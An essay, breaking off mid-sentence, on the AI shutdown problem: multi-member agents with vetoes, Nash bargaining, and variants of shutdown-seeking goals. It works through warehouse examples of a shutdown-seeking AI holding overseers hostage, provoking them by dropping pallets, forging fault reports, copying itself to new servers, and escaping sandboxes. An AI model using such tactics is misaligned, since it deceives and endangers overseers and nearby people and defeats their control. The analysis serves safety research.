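# Manipulation and hostage-taking by members of an AI agent that value shutdown

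## The shutdown button and the agent governed by members with vetoes

The shutdown problem in AI safety is how to design an AI agent that stops when the people in charge tell it to, does useful work until then, and leaves the decision to them. Most work on the problem treats the agent as a single decision-maker with a single goal. A smaller group of proposals builds the agent out of several goal-pursuing parts, called members, and lets it act only when all the members agree. One member has shutdown as its goal, in the hope that this keeps the agent easy to stop.

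For example, an agent might run a warehouse, ordering stock, booking lorries and writing the software that drives the cranes and conveyors. The agent has a task member, which ranks plans by how many parcels go out, and a shutdown member, which ranks them by how well they serve shutdown. Either member can veto any plan, and after a veto the agent does nothing. The shutdown button is on the control room wall, and only the overseers, the people who supervise the agent, can press it.

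The shutdown member cannot press the button, but it can veto the agent's actions. It might block all work until the task member gives it what it wants. Or it might agree to work only if the agent as a whole misleads or frightens the overseers into pressing the button. Researchers have not settled whether a member with that goal and veto would do either of these things, or whether a designer could prevent it. The literature consists mostly of small mathematical models and forum posts.

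### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent prefers one outcome to another if it picks that outcome when it can, whether or not it feels anything. When the outcome is uncertain, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses the example of a Mr Smith who will get a Buick or a Cadillac depending on a coin toss. If the Buick is worth 6 to him and the Cadillac 10, the toss has an expected utility of 8.

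The units of utility are arbitrary. Doubling all of Mr Smith's numbers, or adding 50 to each, changes none of his choices. This is harmless with a single utility function but becomes a nuisance when a designer wants to combine two.

### The three-step model and the five desiderata

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set out the model that most later work starts from. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as correction, and they use the shutdown button as a simplified version of the problem of building such an agent. They stress that they do not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents.

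The agent first takes an action, a1. The overseers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did before taking a second action, a2. In the warehouse, a1 might be a week's plan of work, including the software the agent writes and the reports it sends to the control room. Then a2 is what the agent does on Monday morning after checking whether the button has been pressed.

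An agent with one utility function works backwards through this. For each state of the button it finds the best a2, and then it chooses the a1 with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of a1 = (1 − p) × v + p × s

Here p is the probability of a press after a1, v is the best utility the agent can reach with the button unpressed, and s is the best it can reach with the button pressed. All three may depend on a1. The agent can therefore raise its score by doing better work, or by making a press more likely when s is larger than v and less likely when v is larger. Every incentive to tamper with the overseers' decision arises because the score depends on p.

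*Human Control* (2023) refines the last step by using separate variables for whether the agent decides to obey and whether the system and all its subagents have in fact shut down. The difference matters in the warehouse because the agent might switch itself off and leave the cranes running on software it wrote last week.

The programmers supply the model's two utility functions. U_N is their first attempt to state their own goals, and they want a shutdown button because it may contain mistakes. U_S rewards shutdown. In its simplest version, it assigns a high constant value if the agent shuts down after the button is pressed and a low one if it does not. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume anyone could write U_S. An agent halfway through constructing a building would have to know whether to let go of the heavy machinery immediately, which might endanger people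 nearby, or dismantle the building first, which would keep parts of the agent active for hours or days.

The aim is to combine U_N and U_S into one function U that meets five conditions, which the paper calls desiderata:

1. U rewards shutting down if the overseers press the button.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
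4. U rewards building subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

These conditions are about the agent's incentives, so good behavior alone does not satisfy them. A designer could leave the incentive to deceive in place and add a penalty for deception. Soares and colleagues think this is a bad way to build anything, because the agent would then look for ways to change the programmers' beliefs without meeting the definition of "deception". Code that runs such a search seems dangerous to them even if it finds nothing.

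The conditions also conflict. Making crane software stoppable takes time the agent could have spent on parcels, and the paper leaves open how much U_N the agent should give up for it. The agent should not pursue stoppability "at all costs", because it might then use its resources to verify repeatedly that it could shut down if asked.

Not everyone accepts the ban on causing the button to be pressed. Elliott Thornley kept it when he restated the problem in 2024. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops it, because Thorstad does not assume that an agent does wrong by encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. He has a point about the wording, since an agent that truthfully reports a fault in its crane software makes a press more likely and, in the plain sense of the word, may cause one. Soares and colleagues also remark that an action can change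 the odds of a press without being manipulative. For an agent with a shutdown member, the important distinction is probably between informing the overseers and deceiving or pressuring them, and the five conditions do not make that distinction.

### Why build an agent from members

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to let U equal U_N while the button is unpressed and U_S after a press. Suppose a week of normal work is worth 10. If shutdown after a press is worth 4, the agent gains 0.06 for each percentage point by which it lowers the probability of a press, and it will sacrifice up to that much work to send a misleading report that does so. If shutdown is worth 15, the agent gains 0.05 for each point by which it raises the probability, so it has an incentive to cause a press, as Soares and colleagues prove in general form. Only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives. U_S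 alone doesn't determine that value, because rescaling U_S doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. A technique called utility indifference tries to keep the two values equal as circumstances change.

The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives a reason to think that the trouble goes beyond badly chosen constants. An agent might have a week of poor work or a week of good work, both with the button unpressed, or a week that ends in a press. Designers want the agent to spend effort on turning the poor week into the good one. They want it to spend no effort, however little it would take, on swapping either of those weeks for the week with the press, or the other way round. An agent with one utility function can refuse all such swaps only if the week with the press has the same utility as both the poor week and the good week. The poor and good weeks then have equal utility too,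 so the agent has no reason to work well. The behaviour that designers want therefore requires incomplete preferences, meaning that there are some pairs of outcomes that the agent neither ranks nor treats as equally good.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more formal result along these lines. It holds that no single reward signal, summed over time, can meet all five corrigibility criteria across a wide class of decision problems. It proposes keeping several reward signals separate and ranking them strictly, so that the safety rewards constrain the agent before the task reward counts.

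A committee with vetoes is another way to get incomplete preferences. The warehouse coalition will turn a poor week into a good one if the task member gains and the shutdown member loses nothing. But if the shutdown member prefers a week in which the button is pressed and the task member prefers the good week, a swap in either direction leaves one of them worse off. That member vetoes it, so the coalition uses no resources to influence the button. This is the appeal of the design in its simplest case, where the members consider each swap separately and make no deals.

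### The veto rule and the default action

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, requires both members to agree on what the agent does at each step. If either vetoes, the agent takes a fixed default action. (The full proposal separately prescribes what each member assumes about the button.) So whatever the agent does in the first step must have at least as high an expected value as the default on both U_N and U_S.

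A veto might keep the option of shutdown open. Suppose the task member favours crane software that pursues only parcels and resists anyone who tries to stop it. This plan does well on U_N but presumably worse than the default on U_S, so the shutdown member vetoes it and the overseers can still stop the cranes.

The choice of default action matters a great deal. Designers want one that is not too bad by their own values, and "do nothing" is the natural candidate. But a shutdown member may prefer doing nothing to any other action. Wentworth and Lorell recognize that there must be some way to score higher on U_S than by doing nothing, or the shutdown member will veto every plan and the agent will never do any work.

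The veto rule eliminates some plans but does not choose among those both members can accept, and on its own it misses whatever the members could gain by trading consent. *Why Not Subagents?* illustrates such a trade with pizza toppings. John would veto replacing mushroom with anchovy, and David would veto replacing anchovy with pepperoni, though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they sign a contract giving up these vetoes, mushroom can be replaced with anchovy and then with pepperoni, and both may benefit. But David does badly under the contract if there are many chances to replace anchovy with pepperoni and few to replace mushroom with anchovy.

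### The disagreement point and the Nash solution

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the standard game-theoretic account of deals like this. A bargaining problem consists of the set of utilities that the possible agreements would give the parties, and the disagreement point, which is the utility each party gets if they fail to agree. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement needs every party's consent, while any party can bring about disagreement alone. A member with a veto has this power, and the coalition's disagreement point is whatever the default action is worth to each member.

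Nash proposed a rule for picking the agreement. Write x_N and x_S for what an agreement gives the task member and the shutdown member, and d_N and d_S for what the default gives them. Among the agreements that leave neither member below the default, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

(x_N − d_N) × (x_S − d_S)

He derived the rule from four conditions. The parties never settle on an agreement when another would be better for both. Parties in symmetrical positions get equal treatment. The units of utility make no difference. And if some of the options they passed over become unavailable, they stick with their choice. The weighted form gives up equal treatment and adds bargaining weights that sum to 1, so that the coalition maximises

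(x_N − d_N)^w × (x_S − d_S)^(1 − w)

where w is the weight of the task member.

This example illustrates the rule with invented numbers. The warehouse runs on old software that does not halt cleanly, so doing nothing is worth 0 to the task member and only 2 to the shutdown member. The members have four plans for replacing the software.

| Plan | Task member's utility | Shutdown member's utility | Gains over the default | Product, equal weights | Product, w = 0.9 |
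|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest software, impossible to halt | 9 | 0 | 9 and −2 | vetoed | vetoed |
| Fast software with one emergency stop | 8 | 4 | 8 and 2 | 16 | 6.96 |
| Slower software that winds down every machine safely | 6 | 7 | 6 and 5 | 30 | 5.89 |
| One conveyor, everything else dismantled | 1 | 9 | 1 and 7 | 7 | 1.21 |

The members settle on the slower software with equal weights, and on the emergency stop when the task member has nine tenths of the weight. (The equal-weights column gives the plain product of the gains; raising each gain to the power of one half would not change the order.) The theory also lets the parties agree on a lottery between plans, but no lottery does better here. Wentworth and Lorell lean towards giving the task member most of the bargaining power, so that people can see what the system does when it mostly pursues U_N, with shutdown still available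 later.

The default can also change the outcome. If doing nothing had been worth 6 to the shutdown member, it would have vetoed the emergency stop, and the agent would have switched to the slower software even with a weight of 0.9 for the task member. If doing nothing had been worth more than 9, the shutdown member would have vetoed all four plans.

Bargaining removes one difficulty of the single combined function, in which the size of the reward for shutdown decided whether the agent would avoid a press or seek one. Under Nash's rule, multiplying U_S by a hundred does not change the plan the members choose. The designer has to set the default action and the weights instead of the size of that reward.

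Nash also assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Inside an artificial agent, this holds only if the veto covers everything the members do. Wentworth and Lorell list as an unsolved problem that a member might break out of the negotiation and act on the world by itself.

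## What it can mean for a member to value shutdown

What the shutdown member vetoes depends on what its utility function counts as shutdown. Authors who write about agents that "want" shutdown have at least four different goals in mind:

- (a) the off goal: that the agent be off, whatever the overseers want;
- (b) the button goal: that someone or something press the button;
- (c) the compliance goal: that the agent turn off if the overseers press the button;
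- (d) the deference goal: that the agent do what the overseers want, which will sometimes mean turning off.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is the off goal. The simplest U_S in Soares and colleagues is a compliance goal. The differences are easiest to see if each outcome is scored 1 when it satisfies the goal and 0 when it does not.

| Goal | Pressed, agent off | Pressed, agent still on | Not pressed, agent off | Not pressed, agent still on |
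|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (b) Button | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Compliance | 1 | 0 | blank | blank |

The deference goal has no row because its score depends on what the overseers want, which these outcomes leave out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) records whether the human wants a shutdown separately from whether the agent shuts down. It requires that the agent always have an option it prefers to blocking a shutdown the human wants, and one it prefers to causing a shutdown the human does not want.

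### The missing value in the compliance goal

The blanks in the table come from the original definition. Soares and colleagues define their simple U_S only for the case in which the overseers press. They need nothing more, because in their single agent U_N scores everything that happens without a press. In a coalition, U_N belongs to the task member. The shutdown member has to vote on the week's plan before anyone knows whether the overseers will press, so the designer must either fill in the blanks or tell the member to ignore them. (*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* does the latter, by having the member act as though a press were certain.)

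Suppose shutdown after a press is worth c to the member, and a week without a press is worth k. As with the single combined function, the member has a reason to make a press more likely if c is larger than k, a reason to make one less likely if k is larger, and neither if they are equal. While k is unspecified, c can't be compared with it, so the compliance goal by itself gives the member no reason to cause or prevent a press.

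An example that Thorstad uses for another purpose helps here. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. We can know both preferences and still not know whether the dog would like to be given the order.

There are several natural ways to fill the blanks, and they produce very different members:

- Zero in both. The member now wants a press followed by shutdown. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers this as a goal for a single AI: to press the button and thereby shut itself down.
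- One if the agent is off and zero if it is on. This is simply the off goal.
- One in both. "Turn off if pressed" then means "either nobody presses, or the agent turns off". Goldstein and Robinson read a similar conditional this way in the forum version of their proposal, *Shutdown-Seeking AI*. There the goal is to shut down if the AI develops a dangerous capability, and an AI can satisfy it by never developing the capability.

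Suppose the member assigns a value of 1 both to shutting down after a press and to no press. If the agent manages to turn off after only nine presses in ten, a press is worth 0.9 to the member and no press is worth 1, so the member has a small reason to keep the overseers away from the button. To remove that reason, k, the value of no press, would have to equal the value the member expects after a press, which changes with the state of the machinery.

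An agent may interfere with its shutdown button even if it only slightly prefers one outcome to the other. Thorstad describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results and not about whether it has tampered with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent reliably raises the chance of a press if it prefers what it expects after one, and reliably lowers that chance if it prefers what it expects without one.

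### The four goals in five situations

Suppose the warehouse has a maintenance robot that can reach the control room, and the shutdown member can direct it. With the off goal, the member presses the button at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls an agent like this "suicidal" and describes it as fairly safe but not very useful. With the button goal, the member also presses the button, but it has no reason to let the press turn the agent off. Conitzer notes that an AI still running after a press might press many times, or gather resources to make sure the press counted. With the compliance goal, the member's behavior depends on k. A deferential member leaves the button alone unless the overseers want it pressed. Similarly, in the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that is unsure what its human wants has no incentive to switch itself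 off.

Suppose the button is locked in a safe. (Goldstein and Robinson would lock it away and offer access in exchange for work.) A member with the off goal can use any route to being off, such as cracking the safe, cutting the power or trying to influence the overseers. Cutting the power doesn't help a member with the button goal, which needs either the combination or someone who has it. A member with the compliance goal and k equal to c has no use for the combination. A deferential member has no use for it either, except that it would want the overseers to have it.

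The differences between these goals are clearer when an overseer is about to press the button by mistake. For example, he might misread a temperature gauge and walk towards the button. Members with the off goal or the button goal do better if he reaches it, so they gain from hiding the correct reading. A member with the compliance goal and k equal to c gains nothing by hiding the reading or by pointing it out. A deferential member would want the agent to tell him the correct reading. If he presses anyway, "what the overseers want" could mean either the wish he has just expressed or the wish he would have had if he had read the gauge correctly.

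The overseers might also fail to press the shutdown button when they should. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes a standard called shutdown instructability, which requires the agent to ensure that a shutdown command arrives whenever carrying on would do more harm than good. An agent that meets this standard will sometimes cause a press on purpose. The off goal and the deference goal can therefore both lead an agent to cause a press, for different reasons.

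Suppose next that the same control program runs at a second warehouse. The off goal is incomplete until the designer decides which machines make up "the agent". Thornley's *The shutdown problem* mentions that an agent could resist shutdown by copying itself to new servers. A member that counts only the first installation as the agent would let the task member make as many such copies as it liked. The compliance goal also requires the designer to decide which machines must stop for the agent to count as turned off. A member with the button goal doesn't care whether the copies run. Overseers who press the button presumably want the copies to stop too, so a deferential member also wants that.

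It is hard to decide which copies of an agent the goal should cover. In the comments on the forum version of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the writer Gwern asks whether "itself", for an agent built on a language model, would mean one run of the model, every stored copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces), or retrained versions too. He sees no rigorous answer, only the practical one of including whatever would cause trouble if it kept running, and he thinks a designer who could specify that would already have solved a harder problem. The reply in defense of the proposal is that an agent with human-level general intelligence will have some representation of itself, and the goal can refer to that. This may well be true, but the goal's scope would then depend on whatever representation the agent happens to form.

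A further difficulty is that even a member that cares only about its own agent might help other AIs shut down. Conitzer points out that, under some theories of rational choice, such an AI should help others in its position, because its own help would be evidence that similar AIs were helping it.

Finally, suppose the overseers will turn the agent off on Friday and on again on Monday. A deferential member accepts both the shutdown and the restart. A member with the button goal may welcome the restart if its goal counts each new press. For a member with the off goal, the response depends on how long the goal requires the agent to be off. Goldstein and Robinson expect that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that nobody could disable it permanently while it was off, especially if it also had another goal to return to.

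Goldstein and Robinson are less worried about permanent shutdown, since an agent that has shut down can do nothing more to stay that way. But the agent could still take precautions beforehand. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* describes an agent that first builds a separate system, which then uses all the matter in the universe to ensure that nothing ever reactivates the agent. One commenter on *Shutdown-Seeking AI* imagines an agent starting a nuclear war for the same purpose. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent could take such precautions first, but they expect a quick, reasonable attempt at shutdown to be more reliable, because humans might block an AI that tried to disempower them before shutting down.

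### Shutdown goals learned slightly wrong

A designer might choose carefully among these goals and still get a different one, because training does not copy a goal into an AI. Goldstein and Robinson suggest training an AI in an environment with a shutdown button and giving it a large reward each time it presses the button. They warn that the AI may come to care about the button (the button goal) instead of the shutdown (the off goal). It would then have an incentive to disconnect the button so that it could press it and keep running.

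They also warn that training might produce an AI that maximises the number of times it shuts down. This is easy to imagine with the reward they suggest, which is given at every press and so fits the goal "shut down as often as possible" as well as it fits "be off". A commenter on the forum version describes such an AI as seeking control of both the on-switch and the off-switch and cycling between them forever. A shutdown member with this goal would veto any plan to retire the warehouse agent permanently, because a retired agent can't shut down again.

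Their third warning is about identity, and they credit the most dangerous version to an anonymous reviewer. An AI might regard all its copies, or all sufficiently similar systems, as itself, and try to destroy the world to make sure they were all permanently off. Other views of identity make the goal too easy to reach. If splitting into two systems counts as a kind of death, the AI can satisfy its goal by splitting. If any change ends its existence, it satisfies the goal constantly while working as usual.

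*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an error that could instead give an agent a reason to stay on. Steps towards shutdown are useful to an agent whose goal is shutdown, so it may learn to treat them as rewarding in themselves and stay on to keep taking them. Gwern raises the more mundane possibility that a general-purpose model would learn to press the button only in the training environment and ignore shutdown everywhere else.

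These failures come from thought experiments about single AIs, and nobody has observed them in a trained shutdown member. A designer can't avoid them by giving every outcome the same value. Arbital rejects such a utility function as a shutdown goal because it leaves the agent's behaviour undefined, and undefined behaviour could be coherent and harmful.

### Four tactics

A member that cannot simply turn the agent off might try to get its way by four tactics, which the literature often runs together.

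Holdout means refusing consent to a joint action that the member prefers to the default, until the other members concede something. In the earlier example, the shutdown member valued doing nothing at 2, the software with one emergency stop at 4 and the slower software at 7. If it rejects the software with one emergency stop to get the slower software, it is holding out. A member that rejects software it values at 0 is using its veto as the designer intended. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes a blunt form of holdout, in which a member threatens to veto everything unless it gets its proportional share.

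Hostage-taking means harming others, or threatening to, until someone meets a demand. For example, a member might use a crane to hold a heavy pallet above a loading bay and display a message in the control room promising to lower it safely once the overseers press the shutdown button. The demand need not be for shutdown. Thornley lists threats among the means an agent might use to avoid being shut down.

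Provocation means doing harm so that the overseers choose to press the shutdown button. For example, the crane drops pallets until someone presses the button. The agent sends no message and makes no demand, and the overseers are right to believe that it is dangerous. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent might intentionally do harm in this way to convince its programmers to press the button.

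Deception means making the overseers believe something false in order to change the chance that they press the shutdown button. For example, the cranes work perfectly, but the agent sends the control room a forged report of falling pallets.

These tactics can overlap. A threat that the agent would never carry out is both hostage-taking and deception. When the demand is for shutdown, overseers also find it hard to tell hostage-taking from provocation, because pressing the shutdown button both meets the demand and stops the harm. A fifth tactic is to have the robot press the button, which bypasses the overseers.

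The next table follows from these definitions and is not a published result. It assumes that only the overseers can press the button and that the agent has no other way to turn off. "Yes" means the tactic could raise the member's expected utility, before counting its downsides or comparing it with honest ways to achieve the same end.

| Member's goal | Holdout | Hostage-taking | Provocation | Deception |
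|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Off | Yes, until the others agree to seek shutdown | Yes, until the overseers press | Yes | Yes, to cause a press |
| (b) Button | Yes, until the others agree to seek a press | Yes, until the overseers press | Yes | Yes, to cause a press |
| (c) Compliance, k blank or equal to the value expected after a press | Only for a more reliable shutdown after a press | Only for the same purpose | No | No |
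| (c) Compliance, k lower than that value | Yes, as for the button goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, to cause a press |
| (c) Compliance, k higher than that value | Yes, for plans that make a press less likely | Yes, to deter a press | No | Yes, to prevent a press |
| (d) Deference | Only for plans the overseers would prefer | No | No | No |

In the deference row, "what the overseers want" means what they want when nobody has misled or pressured them. If it meant whatever they ended up wanting, a member could gain by changing their wishes.

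Within a coalition, the shutdown member can hold out alone because that takes only a veto. It needs the task member's consent to provoke or deceive the overseers, because the coalition has to act. Hostage-taking usually requires that consent too, unless doing nothing is itself harmful. For example, if the warehouse supplies insulin to a hospital, the shutdown member can put patients at risk by refusing to agree to anything.

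## Why an agent that wants to be shut down may manipulate or alarm its overseers

An agent with a single utility function has no other members to persuade and no veto to get past, so it will trick its overseers into pressing the shutdown button if that gets it more utility.

### When manipulation pays

As before, the agent scores outcomes by U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and by U_S if someone does. The simplest U_S gives shutdown after a press a constant value, s. The agent chooses between an honest first action and a manipulative one, which are worth v_h and v_m respectively if nobody presses the button. The probability of a press is p_h after the honest action and p_m after the manipulative one.

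Soares and colleagues assume that manipulation reduces the work the agent gets done (v_m is lower than v_h) and makes a press more likely (p_m is higher than p_h). Their Theorem 2 is that the agent prefers to manipulate if s is above some threshold. They write out the proof only for the opposite case, in which a low s leads the agent to prevent a press, and describe the high-s case as symmetric.

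1. After a press the agent shuts down, because U_S ranks shutdown above carrying on. It therefore gets s.
2. The honest action has an expected utility of (1 − p_h) × v_h + p_h × s. The manipulative action has an expected utility of (1 − p_m) × v_m + p_m × s.
3. Manipulation has the higher expected utility when (p_m − p_h) × s is greater than (1 − p_h) × v_h − (1 − p_m) × v_m.
4. Since p_m − p_h is positive, we can divide both sides by it. The agent manipulates when

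s > [(1 − p_h) × v_h − (1 − p_m) × v_m] / (p_m − p_h)

Nothing on the right depends on s, so it is a fixed number, and that number is the threshold.

Suppose that an honest week in the warehouse is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the shutdown button, and that the chance of a press is 10%. Forging a fault report takes time away from the parcels, so the week is then worth only 8 if nobody presses, but the chance of a press rises to 90%. Forgery has the higher expected value when shutdown is worth more than (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8) / 0.8, or 10.25. If shutdown is worth 10, the expected value is 10 for honesty and 9.8 for forgery. If shutdown is worth 12, it is 10.2 for honesty and 11.6 for forgery, so the agent forges the report.

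Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what protects the overseers:

threshold = v_h + (v_h − v_m) × (1 − p_m) / (p_m − p_h)

The lost work, v_h − v_m, is multiplied by the chance that manipulation fails. This is because the agent only misses the work if it is still running afterwards. In the example, the agent stays honest for values of s between 10 and 10.25 only because one forgery in ten doesn't work. If forgery always worked, the threshold would be exactly 10, however much work it cost. (Utility indifference aims to keep s at that value.)

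Thornley proves a related result in *The shutdown problem* for a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximise expected utility. Agents patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button later, and the more patient they are, the more they will sacrifice. This is a problem for designers because long projects need patient agents.

### Deliberate harm

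After Theorem 2, Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that wants to be shut down but cannot press its own button may provoke the programmers into pressing it. The button exists to stop bad behaviour, so behaving badly is a way to get it pressed.

The next table adds dropped pallets to the warehouse example. The numbers are invented.

| First action | Value if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected utility if s = 10 | Expected utility if s = 12 |
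|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10.2 |
| Forged fault report | 8 | 90% | 9.8 | 11.6 |
| Dropped pallets | 0 | 99% | 9.9 | 11.88 |

Dropping pallets ruins the whole week's work, yet it is the agent's best action when shutdown is worth 12. It beats honest work whenever s is above about 10.11. This threshold is lower than the one for the forged report because the overseers will hardly ever ignore falling pallets, whereas they might ignore a report. The result also depends on the simple form of U_S, in which damage done before a press does not reduce the value of the shutdown. A designer could add a penalty for damage, but Soares and colleagues distrust penalties of that kind.

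Apart from the agent's preference for shutdown, the warning has three premises:

1. The agent cannot press the button or turn itself off in some other way.
2. The overseers press the button in response to harm.
3. Harm is the agent's cheapest route to a press, counting both the lost work and the risk of failure.

The second premise is hard to give up because it describes what the button is for. The first and third depend on how the designers set up the agent's environment, and most replies to Soares and colleagues try to change one of these two.

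Thorstad objects to many arguments about shutdown on the grounds that agents may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that such agents would care how the shutdown button came to be pressed. This objection is reasonable for agents in general, but it applies less well to the AI that Goldstein and Robinson propose, because shutdown is its only final goal.

The amount of harm the agent would do probably depends on how much its overseers will tolerate. If they are slow to press the shutdown button, the agent has a reason to do something worse. A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Robinson's paper compares the situation to "suicide by cop", in which a person provokes the police into shooting. The commenter expects such an agent to prefer large harms to small ones, because large harms make a press more likely, though it might spare enough operators to press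 the button. In the example, however, the agent gains almost nothing by going further once the chance of a press is 99%.

### The overseers' dilemma

Once the agent starts dropping pallets, the overseers have no good options. If they press the shutdown button, they reward the harm, and the next agent with the same goal will have the same reason to drop pallets. If they refuse, a harmful agent keeps running. They could have avoided both outcomes by letting the agent shut itself down at any time, but then it would do so immediately and the warehouse would ship nothing.

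Another commenter on the forum version doubts that this risk is worse than the risk from any other goal that depends on human behaviour. The commenter thinks people should commit to shutting the AI down as soon as it makes a plausible threat. This would destroy the AI's immediate usefulness, but it might push developers towards better alignment over time.

The first commenter responds with the example of an AI that wants staples and threatens to blow up a building unless someone gives it $100 for a staples factory. This threat is risky for the AI because people will try to turn it off, which would hurt its chances of getting staples. An AI that wants shutdown doesn't face this risk, because turning it off is both the overseers' defence and what the AI demands. The overseers would also be more tempted to give in. They would have to trust the staples AI to keep its word after they paid, whereas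 turning off the AI that wants shutdown ends the harm directly.

I think the first commenter is right about the incentives. If the overseers committed to shutting the agent down as soon as it made a threat, it would not need to damage the building. But the agent could then get itself shut down whenever it wanted by making a threat, and the overseers would lose its useful work.

### Making work the easiest route to shutdown

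Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI whose goal is shutdown might behave in the most annoying or dangerous way it could find. They present the objection as a dilemma in which either the manipulation hurts people and the AI is unsafe, or people keep shutting it down and it is not useful. They were more dismissive in an earlier draft, where they argued that successful manipulation would do no significant harm because the AI would end up shut down. That argument overlooks any harm the AI does to get itself shut down, and they no longer rely on it in the published version.

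Their main answer is an "unfriendly environment", in which something stops the AI from shutting down until it develops a dangerous capability. The designer might put the shutdown protocol on a website, so that an AI that learned to get online would use that ability to turn itself off. A robot might work in a locked room with the shutdown button outside. Until the AI can reach the website or the button, its easiest path to shutdown should be to do what people ask, after which they let it shut down.

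Offering shutdown as a reward for honest work targets the third premise, that harm is the easiest route to shutdown. In the warehouse example, suppose honest work leads to shutdown in 80% of weeks instead of 10%. The threshold for forging a report rises from 10.25 to 12, but the threshold for dropping pallets rises only from 10.11 to 10.53. An agent that values shutdown at 11 still drops pallets, because doing so leads to shutdown 99% of the time. To remove that incentive for every value of s, the overseers have to shut the agent down after honest work at least as reliably as they do after harm. They also have to start a new agent, or restart the old one, after each reward.

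Goldstein and Robinson also suggest a slow shutdown for an AI that misbehaves. The overseers would reduce its computing power until it is nearly off and can no longer manipulate anyone or speed up the process. If the AI expects this, it may judge that working is a better way to reach its goal than misbehaving. If full shutdown is worth 12 and slow shutdown is worth 6, dropping pallets now scores 5.94, well below the 10.2 for honest work with the original 10% chance of a press.

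Slow shutdown works well against visible harm because it undermines the second premise, replacing the response the agent wants with one it doesn't want. It is less effective against deception, since overseers who believe a forged report will press the ordinary button. With these numbers, they would have to recognise a little over a quarter of the forgeries in cases where they press. Slow shutdown would also give the agent a new reason to interfere with its overseers. Because the agent prefers working to slow shutdown, it would gain by hiding an accident such as a dropped pallet.

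In the forum version, but not the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson imagine a similar setup with separate buttons for a "happy shutdown", which the AI seeks, and a "sad shutdown", which it avoids. Overseers could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad shutdown and so have a way to stop it without rewarding it. But the AI would then have the usual incentive to stop people from pressing the sad button.

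### Failing safely and trying again

Goldstein and Robinson think the advantage of a shutdown goal is that it lets designers fail safely. They do not expect designers to get the environment right the first time. In their example, an AI whose job is to make cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones so that people will turn it off. The designers turn it off, then change the environment or the AI so that the next version gains less from making disturbing pictures than from making cute ones.

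This reply leaves all three premises in place and relies on the harm being small. That is plausible for pictures, much less plausible for cranes, and still less for an agent that can do something irreversible. Goldstein and Robinson say that the manipulation objection is decisive only if it shows that no effective unfriendly environment is possible. They accept that this might be true for superintelligent agents but doubt that anyone could easily show it. I think this standard asks too much of the critic. The overseers need the environment they have actually built to work, and the possibility of a better one may not help them.

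Goldstein and Robinson also suggest separating development from deployment. Developers would first build AIs that seek shutdown and use them to test the development process. Once they trusted the process, they would build AIs with other final goals and deploy those. This is meant to avoid a "safety tax", the useful work that people give up for safety. A high tax could itself be dangerous, because some firms would build riskier systems rather than give up that work.

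The deployed AIs would no longer want shutdown, so they would have no reason to provoke people into shutting them down. But their new goals could give them incentives to avoid shutdown, and Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the shutdown goal would no longer act as a tripwire. It is also unclear how much tests on an AI with one goal would reveal about an AI with another. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their proposal does little about an AI that behaves well during testing so that people will release it.

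### Nested sandboxes

Conitzer extends the tripwire idea by placing the AI inside two sandboxes, or barriers that limit what it can affect. The shutdown button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. Designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, and the inner one only strong enough that an AI able to escape it would start to worry them. The AI's first goal is to escape the inner sandbox and press the button. If it can't, its goal is to help the people it talks to through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

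In this design, if an AI can manipulate people but cannot reach the button, the inner sandbox is too strong. Conitzer proposes letting the AI use its skill at manipulation to get out of the inner sandbox. For example, designers could set puzzles about what other people believe and intend, and open the inner sandbox for any AI that solves them. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the overseers. Designers could also create a public website that opens the inner sandbox when anyone visits it, since an AI that can manipulate people could presumably persuade someone to visit.

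This challenges the first premise for capable agents but leaves it in place for weak ones. It seems to me a better answer to deception than to provocation. Deceiving a careful overseer takes skill that a puzzle can test for, but dropping a pallet takes very little skill. A warehouse agent might fail every puzzle and still be able to frighten the people in the control room because it controls cranes. Conitzer's restricted channel limits such crude harm, but many useful agents need more than a text channel.

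Conitzer also sets out what it would take to prove that the design works. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each capability. A list is dangerous if an AI with those scores could manipulate people, break out of the outer sandbox, release other AIs or do something else dangerous. For every dangerous list, he assumes that there is an "exit list" with lower scores throughout, such that:

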